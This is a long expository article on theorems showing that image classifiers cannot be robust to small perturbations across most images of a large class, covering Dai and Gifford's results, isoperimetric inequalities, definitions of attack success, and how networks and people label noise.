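# Impossibility results for adversarial robustness across large classes of images

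## Image space, class size and the geometry behind the theorems

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "ox" or "traffic light". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs and do it well on ordinary ones. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed that an attacker can find a tiny change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a different label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Many defences followed, but most soon failed. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts how one group broke a batch of defences from a single 2018 conference. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino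 and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weakness persists. It reports attacks on 192 networks, three quarters of them with some defence in place. The changes that fooled them typically averaged between a quarter of a brightness level and two and a half levels per pixel value, on the usual scale of 256.

This record raised the suspicion that the fault lies in the task rather than the networks. Since 2018, several theorems have made this suspicion precise by showing that no classifier, whatever its design, can resist small changes to most images of a class, provided the class is large. The theorems use different definitions of "class", "large" and "small", and most disputes about how they apply to real photographs concern these definitions.

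### Images as points

A square image with n pixels on a side and h colour channels is a list of N = n²h numbers. A 32 by 32 colour image, the format of the standard test collection CIFAR-10, has N = 3,072; a 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for networks, has N = 150,528. If the numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and treated as coordinates, each image is a point in an N-dimensional cube, called image space. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) also uses a finite version, in which each value takes one of 2^b evenly spaced levels, where b is the bit depth. At 8 bits per value, the finite space of 32 by 32 colour images has 2^24,576 members, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of these images look like television static, because the values in a randomly chosen image are unrelated to one another.

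A classifier labels every point in image space, including images of static, and so divides the space into regions. The region labeled "ox" is the classifier's class region for oxen. Dai and Gifford use "class" to mean this region, which changes when the network is retrained. Shafahi and colleagues use it to mean the class distribution, the probability distribution from which real pictures of oxen come, which retraining does not affect.

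The size of a set of images can be measured by volume or by probability mass. Volume is the share of image space that the set fills, with every possible image counted equally. Probability mass is the share of real examples that fall in the set. The two can differ enormously. For example, suppose the real examples of a class "dusk" are 32 by 32 colour images with every value between 0.2 and 0.3, each independent of the rest. A box with sides of 0.1 contains all of these images, so its probability mass is 1, but its volume is 0.1 multiplied by itself 3,072 times, or 10^−3,072.

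A classifier that labels an image "dusk" whenever its average value is below 0.5 assigns half of image space to that class. This region contains every real example of dusk, but almost none of it looks like dusk. The average of a random static image falls within 0.01 of 0.5 about 95% of the time, so a typical image in the region is static with an average just below 0.5. A theorem about most of the region, such as Dai and Gifford's for finite image spaces, therefore describes static in this case and gives a user of the classifier no information about images of dusk.

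### The size of a change

The usual yardstick for a change z, with one entry for each of the N values, is a p-norm:

‖z‖ₚ = (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … + |z_N|ᵖ)^(1/p)

By convention, p = 0 denotes the number of non-zero entries, which is not strictly a norm, and p = infinity denotes the largest entry. Suppose someone brightens a 10 by 10 pixel patch of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.2 in all three channels. This changes 300 values, three for each of the patch's 100 pixels.

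| Norm | What it measures | The brightened patch | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | values changed | 300 | 150,528 |
| p = 1 | total change | 60 | 150,528 |
| p = 2 | Euclidean length | 3.46 | 388 |
| p = infinity | largest single change | 0.2 | 1 |

The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes to an image counts as larger. Shifting every value in the image by one brightness level, 1/255, gives a Euclidean length of only 1.52, less than half that of the patch, but a total change of 590, almost ten times that of the patch. Few people would see the shift, although the patch would be visible to anyone. Dai and Gifford remark that imperceptibility is hard to define formally, and researchers use size as a stand-in for it.

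### When a change counts as a success

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, c(x) for its true label, and x′ for the changed image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what f(x′) has to differ from:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer is no longer what it was.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the image now in front of it.
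- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier no longer gives the true label of the original.

All of these definitions coincide if the classifier was right about the original and the change was too small to alter the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call these conditions initial correctness and truth proximity. Truth proximity alone makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. Both conditions nearly hold when the classifier is accurate and the changes are faint, so the choice of definition makes little difference in practice, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note.

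The choice of definition makes a large difference in proofs, where a "small" change may not look small. Suppose an attacker adds ink to a handwritten 5 until it becomes a 6, and the classifier answers "6". The attack succeeds under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions, but fails under error region because the answer is right. The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. It has no error region, so no attack can succeed under that definition, but it may still be fragile under prediction change wherever two true classes meet.

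Diochnos and colleagues also worked out a family of cases where the gap is reversed. The inputs are strings of random bits. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier has wrongly learned to require those five and 95 others. The classifier is robust if an attack has to change its answer, which takes about 50 flipped bits on average because about half of its hundred bits start at 0. It is far less robust if an attack only has to produce an error. That takes at most six flips on average, because setting the five bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier's answer almost always stays "no".

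Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a mistake. But checking it requires the true label of the changed image, which experimenters usually do not have, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Dai and Gifford's theorem concerns prediction change and requires only that a boundary exists, so it also covers perfect classifiers, whereas theorems about the error region require a classifier that already makes some mistakes.

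### Expansion and the half-space

The geometry shared by these proofs starts with expanding a set by a distance e, which means adding every point within e of the set. If we expand the set of all images outside the "ox" class, the added points are the ox-labelled images that a change of size e could push out of the class. The remaining ox images are safe from changes of that size. If the outside set must grow a lot when expanded, that limits how many safe images the class can contain.

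An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much any set of a given size must grow when expanded. The oldest one concerns the plane, where a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area, and so gains the least area when a thin rim is added. Because these bounds hold for sets of any shape, the theorems apply to every classifier, however smooth or jagged its decision boundary.

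The simplest version holds for Gaussian space, where each of the N coordinates is drawn independently from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Let Φ(t) be the probability that a draw falls below t. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01 and Φ(2.33) is about 0.99. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the corresponding value of t, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

Cut the space with a flat wall and keep everything on one side. The result is a half-space. Turn the axes until the wall is perpendicular to the first coordinate, and membership depends on that coordinate alone: the half-space is the set of points whose first coordinate is below some t, and its mass is Φ(t). Expanding it by e moves the wall from t to t + e. A half-space of mass a therefore grows to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + e). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell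 independently in 1975, makes this the worst case. Any set of mass a, expanded by a Euclidean distance e, has mass at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + e).

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) frames concentration as the problem of finding, among all sets with mass at least a, the one whose expansion has the least mass. In Gaussian space, that set is a half-space.

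With a = 0.01 and e = 2.33, the formula gives 0.5, so at least half of all points lie within distance 2.33 of a set that contains 1% of them. Doubling the distance to 4.66 raises that share to 99%.

The formula does not depend on N, because moving a wall uses up distance in only one direction and the other N − 1 coordinates play no part. Typical distances involve all N coordinates, so they grow with N while the step stays the same size. The length of a random Gaussian point, for example, is the square root of a sum of N squares, each about 1 on average, so it is close to √N, which is 388 for N = 150,528.

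Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a classifier with a flat boundary that gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong when Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to every value. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original image, in any number of dimensions. A typical noisy copy is only 0.17 away if the image has three values, but 5.54 away if it has 3,072, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues attacked several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the nearest errors they could find were mostly at about the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

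The same arithmetic applies to the dusk classifier. Its boundary, where the average value equals 0.5, is a flat surface through the middle of the cube. Half of all the images in its dusk region lie within about 0.2 of that boundary in Euclidean distance, and this figure barely changes as N grows. Two random static images, by contrast, are about √(N/6) apart, which is 23 for N = 3,072 and 158 for N = 150,528. A real dusk image, with all its values near 0.25, is nearly 14 from the boundary at N = 3,072, and that distance grows with √N. The inequality explains why most of the region is fragile, even though every real example in it is safe. It does not apply to the real examples because they are not spread through the space as it requires.

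### Concentration, in two senses

With a = 0.5, the Gaussian inequality implies that expanding any set with half the mass by a distance of 1 leaves out at most 16% of the space. Expanding it by 2 leaves out at most 2.3%, and by 3 about one part in 740. A typical point is 388 from the centre, so almost all of the space lies within a comparatively short distance of any such set. This effect, called concentration of measure, occurs in many high-dimensional spaces. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1, the size of the space stays fixed as N grows, while the step needed shrinks like 1/√N. When distance means the number of values changed, the step grows like √N but typical distances grow like N, so their ratio also shrinks like 1/√N.

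Shafahi and colleagues extended the Gaussian result to the cube by applying Φ to each coordinate. This maps Gaussian-distributed points to uniformly distributed points in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Therefore, if a set fills half the cube, expanding it by a Euclidean distance of 1 makes it cover at least 99.4% of the cube.

The literature uses "concentration" in two nearly opposite senses. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) use it to mean concentration of measure, which makes classifiers harder to defend. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) follows that usage when it describes "highly-concentrated" distributions as the vulnerable ones. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) call a distribution concentrated if it puts nearly all its mass in a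 set of exponentially small volume, and a robust classifier can exist only if some class is concentrated in this way. Shafahi and colleagues use the word in a way closer to this second sense when they require that the data not be "excessively concentrated" for their theorem on the cube to hold. The uniform distribution on the cube is thus highly concentrated in the older sense but not at all in the newer one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "localized" for the newer sense.

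A distribution can be both localised and subject to concentration of measure. The dusk images are highly localised, filling a volume of only 10^−3,072. They are also evenly spread inside their box, so concentration of measure holds there too, with distances a tenth as long as in the full image space. Any half of the dusk images, expanded by 0.1, includes at least 99.4% of them. This does not make a classifier vulnerable on these images if its boundary stays outside the box. But if it mislabels even 1% of them, at least half lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 of a mislabelled image.

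## Any class that fills at most half of all possible images

The dusk classifier has a flat boundary through the middle of image space, and most of its region lies close to that boundary. Dai and Gifford proved that no other boundary is much more robust. For any classifier on a finite image space, if a class fills at most half of the space, small changes can move nearly all of its images out of the class.

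In the abstract of the first version, from 2021, Dai and Gifford wrote that the result holds "for all but one class". In the abstract of the second version, *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Dai and Gifford (2023) give the half-volume condition instead. The later wording better describes which classes the theorem covers, since a classifier with ten labels may well have no region above half, and then the theorem covers all ten. They also state in the 2023 abstract that the bound has the best possible growth rate and that a higher bit depth reduces robustness, both of which they had already proved in the 2021 text.

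### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns finite image spaces where each value has 2^b possible levels. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images. The name reflects that a class containing more than half of all images consists largely of static, and that a classifier can have at most one class that large.

An image is robust to changes of size d if every image within distance d of it has the same label. A class is r-robust to changes of size d if at least a share r of its images are robust to such changes. Unless a class contains every possible image, not all of its images can be robust, because some lie right beside its boundary.

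Theorem 1 then says that for any classifier, any interesting class and any c above 0,

share of the class that survives changes to 2 + c√N values < 2e^(−2c²).

An image survives only if it keeps its label no matter which values the attacker changes or what levels the attacker sets them to. The theorem guarantees that a successful change exists, but it does not show how to find it or guarantee that the attacker can choose the new label. For c below about 0.59, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. Above that, the right-hand side falls quickly as c grows because c is squared.

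For 224 by 224 colour images, √N is about 388. Setting 2e^(−2c²) to 0.01 gives c ≈ 1.63, so 2 + c√N is about 634. At least 99% of the images in any interesting class can therefore be given a different label by changing at most 634 values, or 0.42% of the values in the image. For half of the class, 325 changes are enough, and for all but one image in a million, 1,047 are enough.

The same argument works for whole pixels, with n in place of √N. At this image size, changing 367 of the 50,176 pixels is enough to move an image out of its class, for 99% of the images in the class.

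The limit on the number of changed values also gives limits in other norms. No value can change by more than 1, so each changed value adds at most 1 to the sum inside the p-norm, and a change to d values has a p-norm of at most d^(1/p). With d = 634, the limit is 634 for total change (p = 1) and √634, or about 25.2, for Euclidean length (p = 2). As p grows, the limit approaches 1, which is the full range of a value, so Theorem 1 gives no useful limit in the largest-change norm.

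| Colour image | Values to change | Share of all values | Euclidean length | Distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 93 | 3.0% | 9.6 | 23 |
| 224 by 224 | 634 | 0.42% | 25.2 | 158 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 2,889 | 0.09% | 53.7 | 724 |

Changes of the sizes in the second to fourth columns are enough to move 99% of the images in any interesting class out of it. Dai and Gifford judge whether these changes are small by comparing them with the distance between two random images, shown in the last column. In every p-norm with finite p, that distance grows faster with n than their bound does, so the ratio of the bound to the distance shrinks towards zero. Changes that are small by this measure can still be visible. For example, an attacker who can change 634 values can turn a black patch of 14 by 14 pixels white, which anyone would notice.

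### The proof

The proof uses a Hamming graph, a network of all possible images in which two images are linked if they differ in exactly one value. The shortest path between two images has one link for each value in which they differ, so expanding a set by k steps adds every image reachable from it by changing at most k values. For example, there are 512 black-or-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. Expanding the all-black image by three steps gives 130 of them: the image itself, 9 with one white pixel, 36 with two and 84 with three.

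The proof depends on which sets grow least when they expand. Harper identified these sets for black-or-white images in 1966. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (Räty, 2018) states the result in terms of a particular ordering of all images. A set taken from the front of this ordering grows no more than any other set of the same size. The order is essentially by the number of white values, so the optimal sets are Hamming balls, each made up of all the images within some number of changes of a central one. These balls take the place of the half-spaces in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and Jiang and Yehudayoff (2018), in *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes*, describe Harper's theorem as a discrete counterpart of that inequality.

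The problem is harder with more than two levels per value. Barber and Erde (2017), in *Isoperimetry in integer lattices*, explain that Harper first solved a continuous approximation, and that the optimal sets are no longer nested, so the best set of one size need not contain the best set of a smaller size. To describe the sets, call some of the levels "high", let p now stand for the share of levels that are high, and take all images with at most r high values. The volume of this set, U(r), is the chance that N tosses of a coin with probability p of heads give at most r heads. One change can add at most one high value, so expanding the set by k steps raises its volume from U(r) to U(r + k). By Harper's 1999 theorem, no set of the same volume can grow by less than the slowest-growing case of this kind, where p can be any number between 0 and 1.

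The problem is now to find how much smaller U(r − k) is than U(r) for coin tosses when U(r) is at most one half. Dai and Gifford start with r at the median number of heads. The median is within 1 of the mean, so r − k is at least k − 1 below the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities is far from its mean, the chance of so few heads is at most e^(−2(k−1)²/N). U(r) is at least one half at the median, so the ratio U(r − k)/U(r) is at most 2e^(−2(k−1)²/N). They then show that this ratio only falls as r falls, so the bound also holds for every smaller r.

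The last step of the proof defines the core of an interesting class as the images that stay in the class after any k = 2 + c√N changes. Expanding the core by k steps therefore never leaves the class, so the expanded core fills at most half of image space and the coin bound applies to it. By that bound, the core is less than 2e^(−2c²) times the size of the expanded core, and so makes up less than that fraction of the class. Dai and Gifford present this as a proof by contradiction, in which a larger core would expand into a set too big to fit in the class. The 2 in 2 + c√N allows for the gap between median and mean and for rounding to a whole number of changes. The expansion step in the 2021 text has a factor of 2 where the coin bound gives one half, but this error does not affect the theorem.

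### No lower limit on the size of the class

The argument also applies to small classes, which do worse than large ones. Among images made of 100 black-or-white values, the class with at most 49 white values fills 46% of the space. An image is sure to stay in this class after any ten values change only if it has at most 39 white values, and 3.8% of the class does. The class with at most 30 white values fills only 0.004% of the space. Its images need at most 20 white values to stay in the class after any ten changes, and only about one in 70,000 has so few.

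Concentration of measure, the more familiar tool for this distance, gives weak bounds for small classes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* uses a version due to Talagrand, which says that if a set has mass m, at most e^(−k²/N)/m of the space is more than k changes away from it. The images outside an interesting class have a mass of at least one half, so at most 2e^(−k²/N) of image space is more than k changes away from them. That remainder is the class's robust core. Because the bound is a share of the whole space, it is weak when the class itself is tiny. If the class fills only 10^−1,000 of the space, the bound allows all of it to be robust even when k is in the thousands. For 224 by 224 colour images, Talagrand's version requires about 18,600 value changes to guarantee that 99% of such a class can be moved out of it. Theorem 1 gives the same guarantee with 634 changes, the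 same number as for a class that fills half the space.

Dai and Gifford draw a similar contrast with the earlier theorems of Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody. Those theorems show that images can be moved into a given error region, provided the region keeps a fixed share of the space as images grow. They do not rule out robust classes whose share of the space shrinks to zero.

The theorem has no lower limit on class size, but a real photograph in a class it covers can still be robust. Suppose a classifier gives the label "ox" to one 8-bit photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and to every image that differs from it in at most 10,000 values. All other images get the label "other". The photograph keeps its label after any 10,000 changes, about sixteen times as many as the theorem allows for a typical image in the region. The region still easily satisfies the theorem. With each further changed value,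 the number of images at that distance from the photograph grows more than 3,500-fold, so over 99.9% of the region differs from the photograph in exactly 10,000 values. Changing one more value takes any of these images out of the region. The theorem counts every image in the region equally, so the real photograph has negligible weight.

### How close a classifier can come to the limit

Theorem 2 shows that the √N in Theorem 1 cannot be replaced by something much smaller, such as log N. The proof uses a brightness classifier, which is the same as the dusk classifier except that it compares the sum of the values with N/2 instead of their average with 0.5.

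Suppose a classifier calls an image dark if its N pixel values, each between 0 and 1, sum to less than N/2, and bright otherwise. The dark class fills at most half of all possible images. A change of total size d raises the sum by at most d, so it can move a dark image into the bright class only if the image's sum is within d of N/2. The sums of random images have a standard deviation of about √(N/12), or 112 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The share of images whose sums fall within c√N below N/2 therefore depends on c and hardly at all on N.

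Dai and Gifford make this exact without relying on the bell curve. They split each value into a coin toss, which chooses the upper or lower half of the levels, and a symmetric remainder. No single number of heads in N tosses has a probability above 1/√N, so few images can have a number of heads close to the middle. Adding the symmetric remainder cannot put more images in the band than this bound allows. At least a fraction 1 − 4c of the dark class therefore stays in the class under any total change of c√N − 2. The same holds for changes to that many values, since each changed value adds at most 1 to the total change.

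For the 224 by 224 case, this guarantees that half of the dark class is robust to changes in 46 values, and 1% to changes in 94. The bell curve gives more realistic figures of about 76 and 290. Theorem 1 puts the corresponding limits for all classifiers at 325 and 634, so at the 1% level the dusk classifier is within a factor of about two of the limit.

A variation that counts how many values are in the upper half of the levels, ignoring their exact brightness, comes closer still. The count has a standard deviation of √N/2, or 194, and an attacker needs about 500 changes to move 99% of the darker class. For this image size, the smallest number of changes that works against every classifier therefore lies between about 500 and 634. But the counting rule is much less robust when changes are measured by their total size, because an attacker can raise 500 values by one level each, from just below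 the middle to just above it, for a total change of less than 2 at 8 bits.

For black-or-white images, adding up the pixel values is the same as counting the white pixels, so the dark region and its complement are both Hamming balls. By Harper's theorem, no set of the same size as the complement grows less when expanded. Therefore, no class of the same size as the dark region has a larger robust core.

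Dai and Gifford conclude from the two theorems that n^(1/max(p,1)) is the right growth rate in every p-norm with finite p, for a fixed bit depth and number of channels. A proof that a particular network fails against far smaller changes has to use some property of that network.

### Why finer levels reduce Euclidean robustness

For p = 0 and p = 1, the constants in both theorems do not depend on the bit depth b. For p ≥ 2, the guarantee in Theorem 2 shrinks by a factor of 2^b − 1, while the bound in Theorem 1 still does not depend on b. Dai and Gifford asked whether a better classifier could close the gap between the two theorems by staying robust at every bit depth, and Theorem 3 shows that no classifier can.

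Suppose an attacker wants to raise the sum of an image's values by 1. If each value is either black or white, the attacker must flip one, which is a change of Euclidean length 1. At 8 bits, the attacker can raise 255 values by one level each. The total change is still 1, but its Euclidean length is √255/255, about one sixteenth. Finer levels let the attacker spread the same total over more values, which reduces the Euclidean length.

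Theorem 3 turns this into a limit for all classifiers. For any interesting class and any c above 0,

share of the class that survives changes of Euclidean length c + 2√N/2^b < 2e^(−c²/2).

For p above 2, the size is this length raised to the power 2/p.

The proof uses the continuous cube, which it divides into small boxes with sides of 2^−b, one for each image in the finite space. Every point in a box gets the label of that box's image. The proof first moves from a given image to a random point in its box. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube, due to Barthe and Maurey, implies that most such points have a differently labelled point within a distance c. The proof then moves to that point, and finally to the image whose box contains it. The first and last moves each stay within one box and have a length of at most √N/2^b, which accounts for the second term in the theorem. That term vanishes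 as the levels get finer, and the remaining term does not depend on the number of pixels.

For 224 by 224 colour images at 8 bits, moving 99% of a class takes c ≈ 3.26, and the parts of the path inside the boxes add 3.03. The total of about 6.3 is a quarter of the 25.2 from Theorem 1 and 4% of the distance between two random images. Spread evenly, a change of this size shifts every colour value by about four brightness levels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report attacks on real networks that typically needed smaller changes.

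The table gives the Euclidean lengths at other bit depths, again for moving 99% of a class of 224 by 224 colour images. The two theorems apply to every interesting class. The last column gives the actual length needed for the darker class of the brightness classifier, calculated from the bell curve.

| Bits per value | Theorem 1 | Theorem 3 | Brightness classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 391 | 22.4 |
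| 4 | 25.2 | 51.8 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 25.2 | 3.3 | 0.74 |

At 1 bit, Theorem 3 is vacuous because no two images are more than 388 apart, while the limit from Theorem 1 is close to the true value. From 6 bits up, Theorem 3 gives the lower of the two limits. The brightness classifier loses most of its Euclidean robustness between 1 and 8 bits and hardly any more after 10.

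The bounds in both theorems are loose at high bit depths. Theorem 2 guarantees only 0.038 for the brightness classifier at 8 bits, while the actual value is 1.07. Its proof counts how many values an attacker must change if each can move the full range, but then assumes that each moves only one level. An attacker who moves each value one level would have to change 255 times as many. The proof of Theorem 3 drops a factor of √(2π) from the inequality for the cube. Keeping it would lower Theorem 3's bound from 3.26 to 1.30. Also replacing the estimate 2e^(−c²/2) with the exact tail of the bell curve would lower it to 1.03, not far above the brightness classifier's 0.74 at 16 bits.

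The legs inside the boxes are the weaker part of the bound because their length grows with √N, whereas the Euclidean limit from Theorem 1 grows only with the fourth root of N. At 8 bits, Theorem 1 therefore gives a tighter limit than Theorem 3 again once colour images exceed about 14,900 pixels on a side. Dai and Gifford suggest that a better proof might make the term that depends on bit depth grow as slowly as the limit in Theorem 1, but they leave this open.

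## The exempt class: images that look like noise

Theorem 1 applies to every class except one that fills more than half of image space. A classifier can have at most one such class, because two would overlap. Almost all of the images in it look like noise.

### Why the exempt class is mostly static

The values of a 224 by 224 colour image can be split into 75,264 pairs of side-by-side values from the same colour channel. In a random image, the two values in a pair differ by about a third on average. In most photographs they are much closer, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface. An average difference below 0.2 is therefore a lenient test of smoothness, but by Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one image in 10^1,162 passes it. In a class that holds more than half of all images, at most two in 10^1,162 can pass.

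Much smaller classes can also be mostly noise. If a class fills only 10^−1,000 of the space, at most one in 10^162 of its images can pass the smoothness test. Many of the classes that Dai and Gifford call interesting are therefore also almost entirely noise. A class that fills more than half of the space differs only in that it must be mostly noise wherever its boundary is drawn.

### Why the exemption is needed

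A 224 by 224 black-or-white image has N = 50,176 pixels. Let A be the images with at most N/4 = 12,544 white pixels, and let B be all the others. A random image has 25,088 white pixels, give or take a few hundred, so A makes up less than 10^−2,850 of all possible images.

A typical image in B has to lose about N/4 white values before it leaves the class. An attacker who can change 12,000 values can move fewer than one in a million of B's images out of the class. If Theorem 1 applied to B, 367 changes would be enough to move 99% of them out.

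The theorem does apply to A, and a few changes are enough to move almost any image in A into B. Each time the number of white values drops by one from N/4, the number of images with that many white values falls to about a third. About two thirds of the images in A therefore have exactly N/4 (12,544) white values, and a single change can move any of these into B. Five changes are enough for more than 99% of A.

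The extreme case is a constant classifier, which is perfectly robust but useless because it gives every image the same label. Its only class is the whole of image space, so no change to an image can alter the label.

A class that fills more than half the space can withstand changes to a large share of the values only if it leaves almost nothing outside it, as B does. By Talagrand's inequality, if a class fills half the space of 224 by 224 colour images, about 634 value changes are enough to move 99% of its images out. If it fills 99% of the space, about 1,180 changes are enough. If it leaves out only a fraction 10^−100 of the space, about 5,950 changes are enough, or 4% of the values.

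### Where the photographs are

A white drawing on a black background, with 2,500 white pixels, belongs to A. Moving it into B takes more than 10,000 changes, although one change is enough to move most images in A out of it. Such drawings are so rare in A that they don't affect the theorem's count.

Photographs are just as rare in the class regions of a real classifier. There are about 10^362,507 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels at 8 bits per value. If a classifier labels a thousandth of them "ox", that class contains 10^362,504 images. Theorem 1 allows up to 1% of the class, or 10^362,502 images, to be robust to changes in 634 values. If ten billion people each took a billion photographs of oxen, they would have 10^19 photographs, far fewer than the number of images that can be robust.

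Counting every possible photograph makes little difference. If a lossless compression program could store any ox photograph in half the usual number of bits, there would be at most about 10^181,254 such photographs, because only that many different files of that length exist. They would fill less than 10^−181,000 of the region, so all of them could be in the 1% that survives. Letting the attacker change more values does not close this gap. Even when the attacker can change all 150,528 values, the formula in Theorem 1 allows for more than 10^231,000 survivors, although there would actually be none.

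A simple classifier can also be robust on a fixed collection of photographs. If it gives each image the label of the nearest photograph in the collection, each photograph keeps its label under any change shorter than half the distance to the nearest photograph of another class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical Euclidean distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, though the closest pairs from different classes will be nearer than that. By Theorem 3, for 99% of the images in any interesting class, a change of length 6.3 is enough to alter the label. However, this classifier may mislabel photographs outside its collection.

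Theorem 1 therefore rules out a robustness guarantee that covers most of the images a classifier would call "ox". It does not imply that photographs of oxen are fragile, or that a robust classifier for them exists. Attacks show that trained networks are fragile on photographs, but the explanation has to involve the networks or the way photographs are distributed. Shafahi and colleagues account for the distribution by limiting its peak density, which prevents the real examples from all lying in the small part of the region where images are robust.

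### How trained networks label noise

If a network labels a large sample of uniformly random images, the share that gets each label estimates that class's volume. Haoyue Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, reports these shares for networks trained on CIFAR-10. (This is not the Dai of Dai and Gifford.) A network trained to tell cats from dogs classified 100% of random-noise images as cats. A second network, trained on planes and dogs, classified 99.7% of them as planes. A third, trained on all ten classes, labeled nearly all of them birds.

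Haoyue Dai found the same preference for birds when he retrained the network from different starting weights and when he tried other network designs. He first suspected the last layer, which adds a fixed bias to each label's score. If noise activated none of the feature detectors, the label with the largest bias would score highest. But "bird" did not have the largest bias, and the rest of its score was not small. He concluded that the cause is probably in the dataset, but he did not find it.

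If these shares carry over to uniform noise, "bird" is the exempt class in the ten-label network, and Theorem 1 covers the other nine. They may not carry over exactly. Another experiment in the same paper uses Gaussian noise with the mean and spread of CIFAR-10 images, which samples the cube unevenly. Even so, the shares show that static can get an ordinary label such as "bird".

A network with more labels may have no exempt class. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports the output of Inception-v4, a network with 1,000 ImageNet labels, on 100 images of random noise. The highest average probability was 8.4%, for "kite", followed by 3.1% for "envelope". The top five labels together averaged 19.6%, compared with 0.5% if the network had spread its probability evenly. These averages do not show whether any label ranks first on more than half of noise images, because a label can rank first with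 a low probability.

A network's confidence does not reliably separate noise from real images. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes an ordinary network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that labeled most random images as digits with confidence above 0.5, and some with confidence above 0.9.

Designers can also create an exempt class on purpose. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018), the classifiers learn an extra label for random noise, meant to mark the parts of image space that contain no natural images. The extra label tended to raise accuracy on ordinary test images, especially with few training examples. If the noise label occupies more than half of image space, every class of real objects is interesting, so Theorem 1 applies to all of them.

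### A person as a classifier

Theorem 1 makes no assumption about how a classifier works, so Dai and Gifford apply it to people. They imagine a person in a room who looks at each image that appears on a monitor and chooses one label from a list, or no label. A program stores the answer and repeats it if the same image comes back, because a classifier must always give the same image the same answer and people don't always do that.

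Dai and Gifford then assume that at least half of all images get no label, which holds if no label on the list fits static. The labelled images together therefore form an interesting class. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, Theorem 1 implies that 99% of the labelled images would lose their label after some change to at most 634 values. Dai and Gifford use having a label as a stand-in for having a meaning, and conclude that a tiny change can erase the meaning of most meaningful images.

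Most of these "meaningful" images would be barely recognisable. Suppose a viewer looks at black-or-white images of 224 by 224 pixels and sees a certain figure, drawn with 2,000 pixels, whenever at least 1,600 of those pixels are white. In this crude model, about three quarters of the images where the viewer sees the figure have exactly 1,600 white pixels in it, and static everywhere else. They lose their label if one of those white pixels turns black. A clean drawing, with all 2,000 pixels white, keeps its label until 401 of them have turned black. This is the ox problem again, since a person's clear photographs and drawings could all be in the surviving fraction.

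Anyone could build the room, as Dai and Gifford stress, but nobody could show a person 10^362,507 images. For nearly all of image space, the classifier therefore consists of hypothetical answers, the ones the person would have given. Those answers would be inconsistent near the threshold, and the program would record whatever the person happened to choose, so some neighbouring images would have different labels for no visual reason.

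#### Does static really get no label?

People can find objects in noise if they expect them. In *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019) showed nine people images containing only noise and told them that half contained a face. On average, they reported a face in 23.5% of the images, with individual rates from 9.2% to 44.0%. Only four of the nine showed activity in the brain regions that respond to faces, and the researchers suspect that the others were giving the answers they thought were expected.

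Even at the highest of these rates, more than half of the images got no label. *No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck et al., 2023) describes its noise images, which come from the same line of research, as random combinations of soft blobs of different sizes. Blobs can pass for eyes and a mouth more easily than unrelated pixels can, so uniform static would probably produce fewer reports.

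A forced choice removes the unlabelled class. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people eight images that looked like television static but that networks had labelled as objects such as a robin or a centipede. Given a label, participants had to pick the matching image. They matched each image to the network's label more often than the one time in eight expected by chance.

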